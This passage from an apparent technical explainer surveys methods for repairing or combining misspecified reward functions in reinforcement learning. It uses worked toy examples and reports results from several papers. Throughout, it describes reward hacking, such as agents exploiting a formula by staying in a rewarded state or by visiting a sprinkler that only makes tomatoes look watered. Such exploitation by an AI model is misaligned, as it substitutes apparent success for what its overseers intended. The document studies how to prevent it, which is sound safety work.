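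To correct a learned reward, the engineer collects people's judgements of the behaviour it scored wrongly and refits the reward, because it has no term to delete. This is the better choice when people can recognise the mistake but can't write a formula for it. Judging the behaviour takes up their time, and the refitted reward may lead the agent to other behaviour that the data don't cover.

Combining the two rewards makes sense when each tends to err in a known direction, as in the hybrid checker, whose rules almost never accepted a wrong answer. Limiting optimisation, by stopping early or penalising unfamiliar behaviour, doesn't require the engineer to know which reward is wrong, but it leaves the error in the reward uncorrected.

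### Repairing a formula with comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, keeps the formula and learns a correction for each transition:

$$R_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{formula}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that starts at zero. Any intended reward can be written this way, so the method gives up nothing in principle. It saves data if the formula is wrong on only a few transitions, because the correction is then simpler than the whole reward. Each round has four steps:

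1. Train a policy on the current repaired formula.
2. Record episodes from that policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people to compare episodes of one policy with episodes of the other.
4. Refit the correction to all the comparisons so far.

The trained policy's episodes are likely to show what the formula overrates, and the reference policy's episodes give people different behavior to compare them with.

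Before fitting, the program splits the comparisons into pairs that the original formula ranks as people do and pairs that it ranks wrongly. It then minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the discounted total of the corrections over an episode $\tau$. $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the repaired formula fit people's choices. The middle term discourages changes to pairs the formula already ranks correctly. The last term discourages changes to the better episode of a wrongly ranked pair, so the program mostly lowers the reward for the worse one. This suits formulas that give too much reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common cause of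 reward hacking. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, in case the formula has other faults.

### One repair in the three-state world

The designer's formula gives a reward of 3 for entering B or C, so the trained agent stays at B. Suppose the reference policy always moves on, and each episode starts at B and lasts three steps. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the return under the formula is $3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25$ for staying and $3 + 0 + 0.75 = 3.75$ for the circuit, so the formula wrongly ranks staying higher. The intended returns are 0 for staying and 3 for the circuit, so people prefer the circuit about 95 percent of the time.

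To match that preference, the repaired formula has to put the circuit 3 ahead. If the last penalty keeps the circuit's correction at zero, the whole change falls on staying, whose correction counts 1.75 times over three steps:

$$3.75 - (5.25 + 1.75g) = 3$$

This gives $g \approx -2.57$, so the reward for staying drops from 3 to 0.43. Staying forever is now worth 0.86 and moving on is still worth 4.29, so the agent moves on and its regret is zero. (The 5 percent of answers that favour staying count as pairs the formula ranked correctly, and the penalty on those pairs pulls the correction slightly towards zero.)

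The repaired formula still gives 3 instead of 0 for going from A to B, which is harmless in this world. The new policy behaves exactly like the reference policy, so further comparisons between them can't reveal the leftover error.

The Bradley–Terry loss alone would also fix the agent's behaviour in this example. But if the program made the smallest overall change, it would lower the reward for staying by only 1.80 and raise the rewards along the circuit, including 1.03 more for entering C. Raising those rewards is a problem when the reference policy is mediocre, because the repaired formula then overrates whatever that policy does.

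### How well the repairs worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulators, and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. The grid's formula also rewarded the agent for visiting a sprinkler that only made the tomatoes look watered. The glucose formula counted the cost of treatment while the intended reward measured the patient's health, which is the reverse of the fault described earlier.

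A program simulated all the preferences, choosing between episodes at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the intended reward. Each round used 361 comparisons in the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The program paired every episode from one policy with every episode from the other, so the 361 comparisons involved only 38 episodes. Even so, 6,241 comparisons would be a lot of work for human experts.

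The alternatives were:

- a reward learned from scratch, with or without a penalty for leaving the reference policy
- the unrepaired formula with such a penalty
- residual reward modelling, which also learns a correction, with or without the penalty

The main results are averages over three random seeds. After two updates, PBRR's policies did much better than every alternative except in the traffic task, where they matched those trained on a reward learned from scratch. By the end, PBRR had matched or beaten every alternative in all four tasks, and had beaten its reference policy in each.

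In a rerun with nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each task except traffic. No alternative significantly beat it once comparisons had begun. One significant round out of several is a lenient standard, and most of the reruns were shorter than the original runs. Still, the results are consistent with those of the original runs.

In the grid, after 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch gave points every time the agent entered a square with a tomato, although watering the same tomato again achieves nothing. The agent stayed on one tomato, much as the agent in the three-state world stays at B.

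PBRR did about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, so the reference policy doesn't need to be good. But the formula does need to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the grid task, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance. Noisier answers also lowered performance, for example when the researchers doubled the noise, which cuts the accuracy of a comparison from 90 to 75 percent.

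A repair may fail under further optimisation. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired formulas for longer than during the repair, performance did not decline in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually declined in the glucose task. They suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret of a variant of PBRR grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks. This variant sometimes compares a different pair of policies, chosen because the difference between them is the most uncertain given the data so far. The main experiments did not include this extra exploration, so the regret bounds don't apply to them.

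Another theorem does cover the version without extra exploration. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it earns at least as much of the intended reward as the reference policy. But the proof assumes that people always prefer the episode with less regret, while the simulated answers were partly random and based on returns instead of regret. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor.

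The method can stop too early even when people make no mistakes. Suppose an agent chooses one of four destinations, and the one the formula ranks highest is worse than the reference policy's choice. One comparison is enough to demote it. The agent then goes to the formula's second choice, which is better than the reference policy's. The formula now ranks this pair correctly, so the program makes no further change, even if the formula scores the best destination too low. Extra exploration would help, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider it intractable for complex learned rewards without further restrictions.

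### Corrections without a reference policy

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) also add a learned correction to an existing reward, which can be a formula or a reward learned from demonstrations. They fit the correction with only the Bradley–Terry loss, using comparisons between clips of the agent's past behaviour. They put the original reward on a standard scale and keep the correction between −1 and 1 at each step. The limit keeps the original reward influential but may leave a very large error only partly corrected.

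The method was tested on eight simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, using a known reward to answer the comparisons. It learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from preferences. In two tasks, agents were also trained on the original reward alone. Their success rate never exceeded 60 percent, while agents with the correction reached 100 percent. The correction also overcame an original reward formula with its sign reversed.

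The formula also made training less sensitive to mistakes in the comparisons. In a button-pressing task with 10 percent of the comparisons wrong, agents succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with a corrected formula and 16.0 percent with a reward learned from scratch. With 15 percent wrong, the rates were 46.0 and 2.3 percent.

Cao and colleagues also ran a small test with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons, and the corrected formula again did better than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so the volunteers' answers weren't fully independent of the known reward. On a real robot arm, policies trained with the correction for 800,000 steps in simulation succeeded at a pick-up task 95 percent of the time, while those trained with PEBBLE never succeeded.

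The same approach did poorly in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests. In the tomato grid, the formula sends the agent past a few tomatoes to the sprinkler. When people compare the agent's own episodes, they prefer those where it waters more of these tomatoes. The correction then raises the reward for that part of the grid, and the agent never tries the rest. Using PBRR's three-part loss with this approach closed the gap only in the traffic task, so the comparisons with the reference policy mattered too.

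Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot tasks went better because their formulas already led the agent part of the way to the goal. If so, an engineer can choose between the methods by watching a policy trained on the formula alone. If the policy makes real progress, it may be enough for people to compare examples of its own behaviour. If it has found an exploit, people need to compare its behaviour with that of a policy that acts differently.

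### Treating the formula as evidence

These repairs assume that the formula is at fault and that people can judge the behaviour. When neither is certain, an agent can work with a range of plausible rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a formula as evidence about what its designer wants, not as a definition. The designer chose the formula because it worked in the environments they had in mind, so it is weak evidence about situations that never came up there.

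Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that results from training on a formula in the designer's own environment. If the intended reward is $R$, the method takes the probability that the designer writes that formula to be proportional to

$$e^{\beta J_R(\tilde\pi)}$$

where $J_R(\tilde\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under $R$, and $\beta$ reflects how skilled the program takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate $R$. The candidates need not have the same form as the formula, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out.

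Suppose the designer of the three-state world tested the formula in a version where the agent couldn't stay at B. Rewards of 3 and −3 for staying would have led to the same behaviour in that version, so the formula is not evidence for either value. An agent that plans for the worst case assumes −3 and does not stay at B.

Planning for the average reward would remove this caution, because it is the same as treating the average as certain. But if staying were really worth 10 at every step, an agent that plans for the worst case would earn 4.29 when it could have earned 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, which avoids unfamiliar lava, would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They think the agent should eventually ask the designer about such cases.

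In the Inverse Reward Design experiments, a robot crossed a grid containing lava, which was missing from the training maps and had no penalty because the designer forgot to include one. Robots that followed the designer's formula literally ran into lava more often than robots that used Inverse Reward Design with worst-case planning. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrains. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse Reward Design had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using rewards based on the raw sensor readings, which was difficult because the labels aren't a simple function of those readings.

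In another version, two sensors always agreed during training, but on lava one reported the target and the other reported grass. The formula used only one of the sensors, but a formula that used the other would have led to the same behaviour in training, so training gave the robot no basis for choosing between the sensors. Worst-case planning sent it to a target that both sensors identified. An agent with two conflicting rewards can likewise choose an option that scores well on both, if there is one.

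### When two rewards conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) extends this idea to two rewards that may both be wrong. Ordinary Bayesian updating works badly here because, if two confident sources contradict each other, every candidate reward is very unlikely according to at least one of them, and the result depends on how the model handles improbable errors.

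Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) builds a wider set of rewards from the behaviour that each source reward leads to. It picks a random share, say 30 percent, and simulates a collection of episodes in which that share comes from an agent following one reward and the rest from an agent following the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain the whole collection. Repeating this with different shares produces the set of rewards.

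Every reward in the set leads to average behaviour between that of the two originals. An agent following any of them therefore does at least as well on the intended reward as it would with the worse original, provided it plans in the same slightly random way as in the simulation. In the three-state world, the formula's policy earns 0 from B and the learned reward's policy earns 3.43. An agent that followed a random reward from the set would average about 1.71 if the program weighted the sources equally. The guaranteed minimum is only 0, so the set is more useful for deciding when to wait or ask than for choosing one reward to follow.

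Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this with a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps can be undone. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent's planner penalises any action that would make some reward in the set harder to satisfy later.

| How the agent combines the rewards | What it does |
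|---|---|
| Adds them together | Makes cake or toast |
| Uses MIRD | Makes dough and keeps both options open |
| Uses MIRD with independent features | Leaves the flour alone |

The independent-features version also considers rewards that take each number from either source. One of these gives 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, so the agent avoids using up the flour. Saving the flour is wise if each source may be wrong about a different food. But if one source is right about all of them, the agent has wasted time, because it would make dough under either source's reward. In this case, no method can prepare for more kinds of error and still act on everything the sources agree on.

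The number of combinations also doubles with every feature on which the rewards differ, so ten such features give 1,024. The researchers tested the methods only in this small kitchen, where each reward was a weighted sum of known features. Larger environments would need a faster way to find each reward in the set.

### Why averaging can fail

Averaging is the simplest way to combine two rewards, and it often works. In the earlier best-of-n example, selecting on the average of two scores with independent errors gave better answers than selecting on a single score. In the three-state world, averaging the designer's formula with a learned reward of 3 for entering C gives 1.5 for entering B and 3 for C, and the agent moves on. But if the formula's numbers were more than twice as large, its mistake would dominate the average and the agent would stay.

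Even when two rewards are on a common scale, averaging them can lead to an option that neither reward ranks first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant choosing a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually booked cheap ones. The options cost \$1, \$2, \$6 and \$9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. The reward based on her statement leads to the one-hour flight, the reward based on her past bookings leads to the \$1 flight, and their average leads to the \$2 flight. Alice might be happy with any of the four, so the assistant should ask her before it books.

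Averaging the two rewards can also lose something that following either source alone would have kept. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, and only the first two have a guardrail.

| Route | Formula | Learned reward | Average | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | No |

A robot that follows either reward alone stays behind a guardrail, so people may not have noticed that neither reward has a term for guardrails. Averaging the two rewards sends the robot down route 3, which has no guardrail. MIRD avoids this because every reward in its set preserves features that the two original behaviours share, but it would also preserve any flaw they share.

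Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that adding rewards together is well justified when they correctly describe what different people want, because the result can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. That argument doesn't apply when the rewards are two conflicting estimates of what the same people want.

### Staying near a reference policy

An engineer can also keep the proxy and limit how far the agent moves from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The agent then maximises

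$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \beta F(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $F$ measures the difference between the policies, often as a KL divergence, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. This is common in language-model training, where the starting model is often good enough to serve as the reference.

Suppose an agent at B chooses once between staying forever and always moving on, and the reference policy moves on 90 percent of the time. Under the formula, staying is worth 6 and moving on is worth 4.29. With a KL penalty, the best policy's probability for each option is the reference policy's probability times $e^{\text{value}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

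| Penalty strength | Chance of staying at B | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 3.09 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 14% | 2.96 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 38% | 2.12 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 77% | 0.77 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage, but no setting improves on the reference policy, because the formula is wrong about the only choice the agent has. In larger tasks, the formula may be right about other choices, and a well-chosen penalty can then allow some real improvement.

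The choice of $F$ also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues often got better results by comparing the states two policies visit rather than the actions they take. A small change in actions can lead to very different states, as when one car stops on a ramp and blocks the traffic behind it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with alternatives that included this kind of penalty. PBRR did better, even though they chose the penalty's measure and strength using the intended reward, which an engineer couldn't do in practice. Most of their reference policies were weak, though, so a strong penalty limited the agent's performance and a weak one allowed it to exploit the formula. A penalty is more attractive when the reference policy is already good and the engineer needs protection before new judgements are available.

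### Discounting uncertain rewards

A penalty for leaving the reference policy treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead reduces the score of actions whose value is in doubt:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{estimated value}}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among several value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human ratings, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. An action worth 10 scores 5 if the weighted uncertainty is 1.

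The main test used a grid with three trap squares that gave high rewards but defeated the real goal. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, or 93.6 percent less often. In other results for a grid of the same size, the standard agent made 141 visits and the discounting agent 10, so the proportion is more informative than the counts. Three methods that limit policy changes or lower uncertain value estimates did no better than the standard agent.

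Measuring uncertainty helped much more when agents also acted on it. In a smaller grid, the standard agent visited the trap 16.2 times on average, and agents that tracked both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them to discount visited it 13.5 times. Discounting by disagreement among value estimates cut this to 4, and using both kinds brought it close to zero.

These results are only weak evidence that the approach would work on real tasks. The human ratings came from three simulated raters, one of which was designed to give the traps widely varying rewards, so the raters disagreed on the squares the agent had to avoid. Caution also slowed learning, and in the smaller grid the agent settled on the real goal only around episode 400 of 500. Its true return was −4.0, which was better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still poor.

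The formula also has a problem with negative values. With a weighted uncertainty of 4, an action worth −10 scores −2, so the agent prefers it to an action certain to bring −3. An engineer would have to shift the values to make them all positive, or subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of dividing by it.

The discount could use the gap between a formula and a learned reward instead of the raters' disagreement. In the three-state world, the formula gives 3 for staying at B and a learned reward might give 0. Their average is 1.5 and their standard deviation is about 2.12. If the weight on that disagreement is 1 and no other uncertainty counts, the discounted reward for staying is $1.5/3.12$, or about 0.48. Both rewards give 3 for entering C, so the agent moves there. But the discount would steer the agent away from B just as strongly if staying there were the real goal and the raters had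 missed it.
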